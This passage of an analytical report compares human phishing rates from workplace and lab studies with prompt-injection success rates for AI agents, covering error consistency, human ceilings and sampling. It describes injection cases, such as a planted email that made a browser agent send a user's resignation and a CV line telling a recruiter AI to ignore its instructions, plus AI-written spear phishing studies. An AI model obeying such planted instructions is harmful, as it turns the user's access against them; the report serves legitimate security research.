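Changing the prompt produces more variety. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) generated the same number of artificial participants as each original study had, with matching personal characteristics. But this variety need not resemble the variety among people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Simulated people also failed to reproduce the "wisdom of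 crowds", in which the average of many guesses beats most individual guesses because people's errors partly cancel out. The simulated people drew on the same knowledge, so they tended to make the same errors.

Varying the prompt is still useful in security tests. Companies give their agents different instructions, so trying many versions can show how widely an attack would work. But 100 versions of the prompt still test only one model, so they can't substitute for testing 100 models.

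### Error consistency

Two people who miss different phishing emails can protect each other, while two copies of a model that miss the same ones can't. Accuracy alone can't tell these pairs apart, but error consistency can. As a formula, it is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For two systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

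Suppose a person judges 90 of 100 emails correctly and an agent judges 70 correctly. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. If both are right on 66 emails and both wrong on 6, the observed agreement is 0.72, and κ is (0.72 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.18. A κ of 0 means the person and the agent agree no more often than expected by chance, and a negative κ means they tend to fail on different emails.

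*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced this use of κ, which other fields had long used to compare human raters. In one experiment, people and networks classified images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between people and a standard network, ResNet-50, and 0.066 between people and a network designed to resemble the brain. Between those two networks it was 0.711. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks were very likely using different strategies, while the networks' strategies were very similar.

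*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares the signals behind each decision instead of counting shared errors. By this measure, networks were not significantly more alike than two monkeys were, so it would be risky to assume from κ alone that all image networks are nearly interchangeable.

Differences in accuracy also limit how high κ can be. In the email example, even if the agent had missed all ten emails that the person missed, they would have agreed on only 80 of the 100, and κ would have been about 0.41. If only one side makes errors, κ is 0, and if neither does, it is undefined. Two people usually have similar accuracy, so κ can be higher between two people than between a person and a model.

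*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* shows that when two systems are equally accurate, a κ of 0.3, for example, is what we would expect if one system copied 30% of its answers from the other and produced the rest independently.

In the same paper, the 95% confidence interval for κ is still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, which is roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study of 52 models and distorted images. With 80 trials, as in the silhouette test used by Athreya and Malladi, the interval for a single pair would be about 0.45 wide, if the width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, as it usually does. Averaging over several people reduces the uncertainty only partly, because they all saw the same 80 images.

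The paper then re-analysed the 2021 study. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than models were with people. But the order of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped its neighbours'. In Brain-Score, a ranking of how closely networks resemble the brain, any of the top ten models could have been second in error consistency. The paper recommends at least 1,000 trials per system and items hard enough to give an accuracy of about 75%. It would be hard to get that many trials from a volunteer, and harder still from an employee who is meant to think that the phishing emails are real.

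### The human ceiling

People disagree with each other, so no model can predict everyone's answers. If five of ten people call an image a lion and the other five call it a race car, any single answer will match at most half of them. The human ceiling allows for this by measuring how well people's answers predict other people's.

On the controversial images from Reznik and colleagues, two people agreed 81.3% of the time, while the 17 outside classifiers agreed with a person 67.3% of the time. The gap is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 11.9 to 16.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which people or images the researchers chose. The classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they were not a uniform group.

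A model could score higher than 81.3%, however. Suppose that for each image, nine in ten people choose one answer and the rest choose the other. Two people picked at random will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. But a model that always gives the most common answer will agree with a random person 90% of the time, so a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being "more human than humans".

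For this reason, Reznik and colleagues also calculated a ceiling from majority votes. The majority vote of the other nine viewers matched a person's answer 85.9% of the time. When the vote included the person's own answer, the figure rose to 88.1%. The first figure slightly underestimates the ceiling because nine people are a small sample, and the second overestimates it because each person's answer helps to predict itself.

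The classifiers' apparent closeness to people depends on which ceiling is used. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the classifiers were 17.3 points above chance. That is 55% of the way from chance to the agreement between two people, but 48% of the way to the lower majority-vote figure.

A human ceiling limits how well a model can predict people, not how often it can be right. If staff disagree about whether an email is genuine, an agent with access to the sender's records may outperform all of them, so its agreement with staff would be a poor measure of its safety.

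### Who should "the human" be?

Many papers report a human score with little information about the people who produced it. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) give examples of papers that omit the number of people, their expertise or how much their scores varied. One claim that a classifier had beaten people at labelling images was based on a single person's results. Cowley and colleagues recommend choosing novices, experts or both, depending on the question, and keeping members of the research team out of the sample.

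An average describes typical performance but doesn't show the spread. Suppose clerks at each of two companies catch 80% of forged invoices on average. Individual rates range from 76% to 84% at one company and from 50% to 98% at the other. An agent that catches 85% beats every clerk at the first company but may do worse than nearly half the clerks at the second.

Experts are the right comparison if experts would otherwise do the job. If trained investigators now check a bank's payments, the bank learns little from finding that an agent spots fraud better than members of the public do.

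A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If they all miss the same cases, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. A majority vote is therefore a fair standard for a job in which several people review each case, but a harsh one for a job that people do alone.

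The best performer's score depends on the number of people tested. If everyone has the same 80% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, the best of ten people will typically score about 88%, and the best of 100 about 92%, purely by luck. Retesting the top scorers on new questions would show how much of their lead was real.

When an attacker needs only one password, the least careful employee may matter most. The average employee's vulnerability would then understate the company's risk.

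Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general standard for comparing AI systems with people. The human sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. The aim is a broad sample of people who have the knowledge usually developed by adulthood and through schooling. People and systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools.

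The proposal ranks each system by the percentage of people it outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring systems to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to measure.

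This is a sensible default for claims about people in general, and percentiles show how much people vary, which an average does not. The default is less suitable for many security questions. A company needs to know about its own staff, and this sample would leave out people who left school early, whom fraudsters also target.

### People, items and models as separate samples

Suppose a researcher sends an agent 100 malicious messages ten times each, and it obeys 50 of the 1,000 times. If all 1,000 answers were independent, the 95% interval for its success rate would be about 3.7% to 6.5%. But if the agent obeyed the same five messages all ten times, the repeats added no information, so the researcher effectively has 100 observations and the interval is about 2% to 11%.

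Most cases lie somewhere in between. A common approximation for the effective number of observations is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of answers, m is the number of repeats per message, and ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same message. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth about 182 independent ones. The same formula applies to people. If 200 employees each judge five emails, the study has 1,000 answers but only 200 people.

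Lin warns that treating a model's repeated answers as independent participants inflates the sample and makes results look too certain. Lin's companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), advises basing sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts or model runs. It also warns against using simulated answers to decide how many people to recruit. Models' answers vary much less than people's, so the calculated sample will be far too small.

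The test items are a sample too. A company that sends one fake parcel notice to 5,000 employees learns precisely how they respond to that notice, but little about how they would respond to a forged invoice.

One way to account for variation among both people and items is to resample both. Reznik and colleagues drew a new set of participants at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, did the same with the images, and recalculated the results. They repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. But they had only one trained version of each classifier, so they could not separate the effects of a classifier's design from chance variation in its training.

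The luck of a single training run can reverse a comparison. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of training-text collections using one model from each. In 23.4% of cases, this ranked the two collections in the opposite order from the averages of all six models per collection. A single model's result was typically about 3.4 percentage points from its collection's average, and using three training runs reduced this to about 2 points.

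How much variation a study needs depends on what it claims:

| Claim | What the sample must include |
|---|---|
| At least one model resists these attacks better than these people do | Enough people and attacks; one model is enough |
| This agent is safer than our staff | Our staff, a range of likely attacks, and repeated tries on this agent |
| Models trained in this way are safer than people | The above with a wider sample of people, plus several training runs |
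| AI models are safer than people | The above, plus many models from different developers |

A company choosing an agent doesn't need new training runs, because it will use the model it tested. It should test again after every update, though, since the new version may have different weaknesses.

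## How often people fall for phishing

In published studies, some phishing emails fooled fewer than 2% of the people who received them, and others fooled more than 70%. Much of the difference comes from how convincing the emails were and how the researchers counted.

### What a phishing rate counts

Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 employees. A filter stops 500 of the messages, and 400 people open theirs. Of these, 50 click the link, 20 go on to type in a password, and 40 report the email to the security team.

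| | Of 1,000 sent | Of 500 delivered | Of 400 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Gave a password | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Reported | 4% | 8% | 10% |

One newspaper could report that the attack fooled 2% of staff and another that it fooled 12.5%, and each would have a basis for its figure.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company sent each of them eight fake phishing emails, such as parcel notices and requests to confirm a password. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails. In response to 4.14% of them, employees did something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document).

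Both figures are approximate. Three of the eight emails had attachments, and the company could not tell when someone opened one without enabling macros, so the click rate is too low. The company also didn't check the passwords people entered, so some of the people counted as victims may have typed nonsense.

Counting people instead of emails gives much higher figures. By the end of the study, 32.1% of the employees had clicked at least once and 25.4% had done something dangerous.

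In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US health system that sent them one fake phishing email a month for eight months. After the first month, 9.7% of employees had clicked, and after the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once. A rate per person therefore means little unless the study also gives the number of emails each person received.

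Both studies sent people eight emails, but 56% clicked at least once in the health system and 32% in Lain and colleagues' study. The second figure is lower partly because two thirds of the employees in that study saw a warning banner above each fake email. The paper's counts imply that people clicked on about 10% of emails without a banner and 3.5% of those with one. In the health system, where the experiment added no such banners, people clicked on about 13% of emails, so the two workforces were more alike than the 56% and 32% figures suggest.

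Some people fall for an email and then report it. Among employees who got no training page after their mistake, 6% of those who did something dangerous reported the email immediately. Overall, employees reported about 9% of the fake emails, and roughly a tenth of those reports arrived within five minutes. Quick reports let a security team warn everyone else, so a company where 8% click and 8% report may be safer than one where 5% click and nobody reports. (Reports include false alarms too. About half of the genuine emails that employees reported were harmless.)

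The measured rate also depends on which accounts and clicks researchers include. Ho and colleagues dropped employees who never logged in to their email during the study, because they could not have fallen for anything and including them would have made the rate too low. They also dropped clicks from Microsoft's network, because its security software sometimes follows links automatically and counting those clicks would have made the rate too high.

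### The effect of mail filters

UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and its filter blocks half of them, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). The experimenters' emails bypassed the filter because the security team had set the email system to let them through. In two months of the experiment, the team got this setting wrong for one group of employees, and the system quarantined nearly all of that group's test emails. A real attacker sending the same emails the same way might have reached almost nobody.

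Most phishing rates describe what people do with messages that get past the email filter. This can distort comparisons between kinds of attack. Suppose people click on 4% of the generic emails that reach them and 10% of the personalised ones. If the filter stops 95% of the generic emails and half of the personalised ones, an attacker gets 2 clicks per 1,000 generic emails sent and 50 per 1,000 personalised ones. In an experiment that skipped the filter, personalised emails would appear 2.5 times as effective as generic ones, but the attacker would get 25 times as many clicks from them.

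### People who don't know about the test

In a field experiment, people receive the test message in their own inbox without knowing it is a test. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues ran an early one (*Social Phishing*, 2007) with students aged 18 to 24 at Indiana University. They collected lists of friends from social network sites and sent each student an email that seemed to come from a friend. The email linked to a site that was plainly outside the university's web domain and asked for the student's university password. The university's login system checked each password, without storing it, so that only valid ones counted.

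When a phishing email seemed to come from a friend, 72% of students gave their password, compared with 16% when it came from an invented stranger with a university address. Among science students, 77 of the 96 who heard from a "friend" fell for it, but none of the 17 who heard from the stranger did. After students entered their passwords, the site claimed its server was overloaded and asked them to try again later, and some entered their passwords many times.

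The researchers picked students who had revealed a lot about themselves online, so the 72% figure doesn't describe students in general. But the gap between 72% and 16% is strong evidence that the apparent sender matters.

Attackers can now use AI to personalise phishing emails cheaply. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested this on staff at a German university in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. For each of 3,310 people, a program searched the web for their email address, wrote a profile and wrote an email based on it, for about three cents. These emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with about 4% for generic emails, whether a person or an AI had written them. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each target did better, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails.

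The 10.0% figure is a share of the emails sent, while the paper's other rates are shares of the emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it is 10.4%, so the mismatch makes little difference here. The topics of the emails are a bigger complication. The personalised emails were mostly about things like conferences and research projects, while the generic ones were a password reset and a staff survey, so some of the difference in rates may come from the topic rather than the personal details.

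These rates are probably lower than a surprise attack would achieve, because the university insisted on briefing all staff a week before the first email. The briefing included an instruction to delete anything suspicious.

### People who know they are in a study

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, found much higher rates among 101 volunteers recruited around universities. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person. Of the volunteers who received ordinary scam email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% both for an email by human experts and for emails that an AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

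The volunteers had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, and had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", so an unexpected offer related to their research was less suspicious to them than it would be to most people. Heiding and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model, whereas Czybik and colleagues used models that an attacker could run on private computers.

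Each group had only about 25 people, so an observed rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 72%. The study shows that targeted emails worked far better than the ordinary one, but it can't show that AI and human experts are equally good at writing them.

An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), adds that only 60 of the 101 volunteers were active after signing up, and suggests that the true rates might be even higher. The percentages imply about 44 clicks in all, or 73% of the active volunteers. Dividing by 60 would overstate the rate, though, because the researchers counted volunteers as active if they clicked or if they claimed their gift card or donation within a week. The 60 therefore include everyone who clicked, but not people who read the email, ignored it and forgot the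 gift card.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people clicked, or 11% of the volunteers. Each person received between one and three emails, 268 in total, so the rate per email was 4.5%. The volunteers had agreed to join a study on emails and got their messages within a few days, which the researchers think may have made them more cautious.

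The students and academics (54%) got emails tailored to their work, while the retired people (11%) got template emails, such as an offer of free coffee, so the figures don't show that the first group is five times as gullible. The second study also had no younger participants to compare with, and members of a computer club may know more about online fraud than most people their age.

Other studies show people example emails and ask for a judgement instead of sending them phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gave each participant three phishing emails and two harmless ones and measured how suspicious the emails seemed. The researchers chose this design because attacking real targets raised "substantial ethical concerns". Ratings like these can show which of two emails is more convincing, but not how many people would click on either when they're busy.

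Laboratory studies can underestimate or overestimate how often people fall for phishing. People asked to look for suspicious emails find more of them than people trying to clear an inbox, so a study may make people look too safe. But participants playing an invented employee can't check whether that employee is expecting a parcel, and they lose nothing if they guess wrong, which may make them look too careless. Field experiments avoid these problems but have others. Their test emails skip the email filters, which raises the success rate per email sent, while employees who know their company runs phishing tests may be more suspicious than usual.

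| Study | Who was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jagatic and colleagues | Students, unaware | 16% gave a password to a stranger, 72% to a "friend" |
| Lain and colleagues | Company staff, unaware | Clicks on 5.7% of emails; 32% of people clicked at least once in eight emails |
| Ho and colleagues | Health system staff, unaware | Clicks on about 13% of emails; 56% of people clicked at least once in eight months |
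| Czybik and colleagues | University staff, briefed a week before | Clicks on about 4% of generic emails, 10% personalised by AI, 24% personalised by a person |
| Heiding and colleagues | Volunteers who expected marketing emails | 12% clicked on an ordinary email, 54% to 56% on targeted ones |
| Heiding and Lermen | Older volunteers in "a study on emails" | Clicks on 4.5% of emails; 11% of people clicked |

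### Limits on deception

Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, describe ethics and accuracy as opposing demands. An experiment must not put anyone at risk, but if it is milder than a real attack, its success rate will only be a lower bound on the real attack's. Asking people to consent to a particular phishing email would also reveal that it is phishing.

Researchers have handled consent in different ways. Heiding and colleagues misled volunteers about the purpose of the emails and told them the truth afterwards. Jagatic and colleagues, with the approval of the university's ethics board, asked nobody in advance and told everyone afterwards. Of the 1,731 people involved, including those whose names appeared as senders, 30 complained, and some wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted. Most of the targets fell for the email, but nobody who commented on the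 project's blog admitted to it, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they have ever been phished.

The employers in the two large workplace studies already ran phishing tests, and staff knew that the tests happened but not when. Neither employer asked staff for consent to the study or explained it to everyone afterwards. UC San Diego Health assured staff that their results would not affect their jobs.

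Employers also limit what the emails can say. The company in Lain and colleagues' study cancelled a ninth email, in which the sender posed as the chief executive, because it caused too much confusion. Field experiments therefore probably leave out some of the most effective attacks.

### How hard the email was to spot

Ho and colleagues used ten different phishing emails. A notice about an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, and one about holiday policy got clicks from 30.8%. A company that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June could therefore report a 94% drop in its click rate even if its staff were as vulnerable as before. Because click rates depend so much on the email, a company whose staff click on 5% of crude emails may be more vulnerable than one whose staff click on 12% of convincing ones.

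NIST, the US standards institute, developed the Phish Scale to rate how hard a phishing email is to recognise. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Does Phishing Training Work?*, summarise it as two questions: how similar is the content to the recipient's everyday work, and how many cues, such as a misspelling or an odd sender address, give the email away? An email with few cues and a relevant subject is hard to recognise (*Profiler*, 2022). The scale is used to interpret the click rate of an email already known to be fake, not to detect phishing.

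An accountant who pays forty invoices a day may well open a fake one with a misspelt company name and a strange link. A nurse who never handles invoices will probably wonder why the same email came, so it is harder for the accountant to recognise as phishing. A difficulty rating therefore applies to an email and its recipients together, and a company can't simply copy another company's rating.

*What You See is Not What You Get* (2023) describes an organisation that used the scale to choose its test emails. Its IT department asked for a moderately difficult email, so the researchers wrote a notice about held messages, similar to the organisation's real notices. The same email would be easier to spot in an organisation that never sends such notices.

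Rozema and Davis found that people clicked more often on emails with a higher difficulty rating, so the scale measures something relevant. But a rating can't predict a click rate exactly. In the health system, emails about holiday policy and staff benefits enrolment both concerned most employees, yet their click rates were 30.8% and 7.6%, respectively.

A phishing rate can't serve as a baseline without a rating of how hard the emails were to spot, because a different result could come from different people or different emails. A rating makes rough comparisons possible. Sending the same email to a comparison group at the same time is better, and studies of training need to do this anyway.

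### Whether training works

Many companies use embedded training, in which anyone who clicks a fake phishing email lands on a page that explains the mistake. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) notes that click rates fell in some studies of this method, stayed the same in others and rose in others. Much of the earlier, favourable evidence came from laboratories or from companies that compared their staff before and after training, without an untrained group.

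The two large workplace studies randomly assigned employees to training or no training. In Lain and colleagues' study, the half of employees who got the training page after a mistake clicked on about 6.1% of emails, and the other half clicked on about 5.2%. Training seems to have made people slightly more likely to click. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. They may have thought the company had protected them from a real attack, but this is a guess, since only 151 people completed the survey.

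Ho and colleagues found that training had a small benefit. The click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups, or about 17 fewer clicks when 1,000 people receive an email, while the choice of email could change the number of clicks by almost 300. After the researchers adjusted for the emails people received and their earlier mistakes, the trained groups' odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval: 5% to 14%).

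One reason for the small effect is that few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, about one person in ten in a typical month. More than half of the visits lasted under ten seconds, and people finished the material only 24% of the time. In one of the laboratory studies, volunteers spent 15 minutes on training. The small difference between the groups shows that the programme did little, but we can't infer from it how much people would gain from training they actually followed.

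Completing interactive training may make people less likely to fall for phishing. Among people assigned to an interactive exercise, those who had completed it at least once had 19% lower odds of later clicking on a phishing link than those who hadn't. They may simply have been more careful people. Ho and colleagues point out that people who completed a plain page of advice did no better than those who closed it. If finishing were just a sign of being careful, they should have done better. But finishing the exercise required answering every question, while finishing the page only required pressing a button at the bottom, so the exercise may have picked out a more diligent group.

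The health system also required general security training every year. Employees who had just taken it were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months before. This doesn't prove that the training was useless, because everyone had to take it, leaving no untrained group to compare. But we would expect the benefit of a lesson to fade over the year, and any benefit from this one didn't noticeably fade.

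Smaller experiments are sometimes more encouraging. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes one with 355 university students and staff, in which some learned mindfulness techniques, some learned rules for spotting phishing, and some had no training. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely to fall for a fake email than the other two groups. Ten days is a short time, however, and Ho and colleagues cite research in which the benefits of training disappeared after one to five months. Rozema and Davis first reported, on a conference poster, that interactive training increased the reporting of phishing by 37%, but their full paper is titled *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*.

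Phishing training may help no more than a reminder. Ho and colleagues describe a later experiment by Lain's team in which training reduced mistakes slightly, but no more than an email that warned of consequences for anyone who failed another test.

The warning banners in Lain and colleagues' study reduced clicks by about two thirds, a much larger effect than training had in either workplace experiment. A short banner worked about as well as one that listed the reasons for suspicion. But the company put these banners only on its own fake emails, so some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. In normal use, banners would also appear on harmless emails, and people might start to ignore them.

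Ho and colleagues suggest that companies would do better to spend on technical protection. A password manager that fills in passwords only on the correct website can protect someone who has already clicked, and so can a hardware key required to log in. With such protection, a company could lose far fewer passwords even if its click rate stayed the same.

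## Phishing rates as a baseline for prompt injection

A security team deciding whether to let an AI agent handle email may want to compare the agent's prompt-injection rate with its staff's phishing rate. Employees in Lain and colleagues' study clicked on 5.7% of fake phishing emails. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), malicious instructions in outside material succeeded against that model in 0.21% of queries. This 27-fold difference doesn't show that the agent is 27 times as safe, because the first figure counts clicks on emails that a company wrote for its staff, while the second counts successes by an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train the model. A better study could remove some of these differences, but its usefulness would still depend partly on whether prompt injection is a kind of phishing, and people who work on the problem disagree about that.

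### The case for the comparison

In 2025 OpenAI called prompt injection a form of social engineering (the manipulation of people rather than software) and likened it to phishing emails and web scams. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams, will probably never be fully "solved". In its demonstration with Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

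Phishing and prompt injection both exploit misplaced trust in a message. The attacker has no access to the company's files, so he writes a message to get the person or AI agent reading it to use their access for him. The agent may have replaced a person who handled the same inbox, and may have the same power to send files and approve payments. The company then has to compare the two risks, even if the agent and the person fail for different reasons.

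OpenAI also argues that the two kinds of attack are becoming more alike. Early injections could be blunt commands planted in a Wikipedia article. As models got better at ignoring these, attackers began to write messages that could pass for ordinary business. In 2025, outside researchers reported one that posed as a follow-up about a company restructuring. It worked 50% of the time in tests with one user request. OpenAI says that filters usually miss such messages because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says using one won't always be practical or worth the cost.

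### The case against it

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a model's mistake may differ from a person's. It mainly criticizes a different analogy, the one between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form and the database behind it runs the command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far.

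His example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The system may obey, but a human recruiter who found the sentence would be more likely to reject the applicant. People fall for false claims of authority, but they rarely mistake a line in a document they are assessing for an order from their boss.

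OpenAI's observation about newer attacks partly answers this objection. If the attacks that work best on agents now resemble the ones that work on people, then how often people fall for such messages becomes a more relevant comparison. But similar messages can succeed for different reasons, and a model that has learned to ignore crude commands may still be unable to reliably distinguish instructions from data.

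The two sides mostly agree on defence. David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that outsiders can always trick into using its powers for them. He therefore recommends limiting those powers, as OpenAI does. He discusses a rule that an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw. Companies can train people to resist scams, but only the developer can fix the flaw, so the comparison makes it seem acceptable for agents to fail because people do too.

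The point about training is weaker than it sounds, because phishing training made almost no difference in the two large workplace experiments. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, whose success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. So far, developers seem to have had more success training models than employers have had training staff, at least against a familiar attacker. The Decoder's point about responsibility is stronger, since a customer who buys an agent can reasonably expect its maker to fix its defects.

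Two practical differences also make the rates hard to compare. A message that fools one copy of a model may fool thousands, and an attacker loses little when an attempt fails. An attacker can also rehearse on a copy of the model, which a phisher can't do with a person. OpenAI's automated attacker, for example, tries each injection in a simulator, reads the agent's private reasoning and revises the attack before using it.

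*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), a report on an email agent by the security company Varonis, distinguishes "agent phishing" from indirect prompt injection, where the instructions sit in material the agent is only supposed to read. In agent phishing, a believable request arrives through a normal channel and the agent acts on it without checking who sent it. Varonis concedes that some cases fall in between, because an email asking for a password is both a request and an instruction.

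A person and an agent can receive the same fraudulent email, so the rate at which people fall for phishing is a natural baseline for the rate at which agents do. It is a much poorer baseline for attacks that hide instructions in a web page, because a person would never see those instructions or would find them absurd.

### Current prompt-injection rates

The table gives some results from 2026. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, and its figures come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

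| Test | Model | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average per query | 3.77% |
| OpenAI, indirect attacks | GPT-6 Astra | Average per query | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, 19 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6 | One | About 18% |
| Gray Swan, 19 scenarios | Claude Mythos Preview | One | 0.1% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, 100 scenarios | Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 per scenario | 34% |

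Leading models have clearly become harder to attack. Mythos Preview's rate stayed near zero even with 100 attempts, and Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Gemini 4 Argon's 34% counts any success within 320 tries, so it doesn't mean that the model is 160 times as vulnerable as GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6 Astra had a 0.21% chance of failing on each independent query, it would fail at least once in 320 queries about 49% of the time. That calculation is only illustrative, because the two tests used different attackers and scenarios.

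News reports often leave out the number of attempts. The Decoder reports that targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than three times out of ten, but doesn't say how many tries the attacker had for each.

The outcomes counted as success also differ. OpenAI counts an indirect attack as successful if it redirects the agent beyond what the user asked for. Kurakin and colleagues required the agent to take one particular unrelated action. Neither is equivalent to a click on a phishing link, which may do no harm.

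Safeguards around the model can stop an attack even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. ChatGPT's Safe Url, for example, checks whether information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party, and if so, either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's extra defences, while OpenAI's account of its prompt-injection tests doesn't specify which safeguards were on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* rightly warns that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in actual use.

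GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% may also understate the model's vulnerability, because OpenAI uses the same kind of automated attacker for training and testing. In its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, but it doesn't describe doing this for its internal prompt-injection tests. An employer would have the same problem if it trained staff on one person's fake phishing emails and then tested them with more emails by that person.

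### Phishing written for people

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* comes closer to testing agents on the kind of phishing people face. Its benchmark, PhishNChips (March 2026), contains 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. An AI model wrote the text. The phishing emails contain real links from lists of confirmed phishing sites, and they are meant to deceive people, not to exploit weaknesses specific to models.

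Eleven models judged all 2,000 emails under each of ten system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. In each of these 220,000 decisions, the model either proceeded with the email's link or blocked it. The table shows averages over the 11 models for the six main prompts.

| System prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
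| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Trust the context | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

Individual models varied even more. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model from OpenAI, let through under 1% of phishing emails with the security prompt and 97% with the efficiency prompt. The efficiency prompt described an executive assistant whose main concern was to avoid delays, similar to what a company selling a productivity tool might write.

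The legitimate emails help show what the prompts changed. The security prompt made agents block far more of both phishing and legitimate email. With the efficiency prompt, agents let through more phishing than with the minimal prompt and also blocked slightly more legitimate email. A change in caution alone would not do both, so the efficiency prompt seems to have made agents worse, on average, at telling the two kinds apart.

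The paper compares the 97% with human failure rates of roughly 9% to 20% in phishing simulations. This sets the worst combination of model and prompt against average results for people. The average agent let through 7% of phishing emails with the security prompt, which would make agents look safer than people, and 55% with the efficiency prompt, which would make them look far more vulnerable. The tasks also differ. Employees in a simulation are doing their ordinary work, while the agents had to judge every email, and half of the emails were phishing. With the security prompt, the average agent also refused 57% of legitimate emails, which would be unacceptable from an employee.

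Some of the other prompts told agents to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the link. With one of these, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate email. But the domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails, so the rule suited this benchmark unusually well. Under the same rule, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, such as a colleague's link to a document on an outside service. It caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails in which the domains matched.

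These results are a poor guide to the best current agents, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the study left out the slower, more expensive ones. They do show that an agent's phishing rate means little unless it is reported with the agent's instructions. The same is probably true of people, who may handle email differently if their manager has just complained about slow replies.

### Phishing tuned to agents

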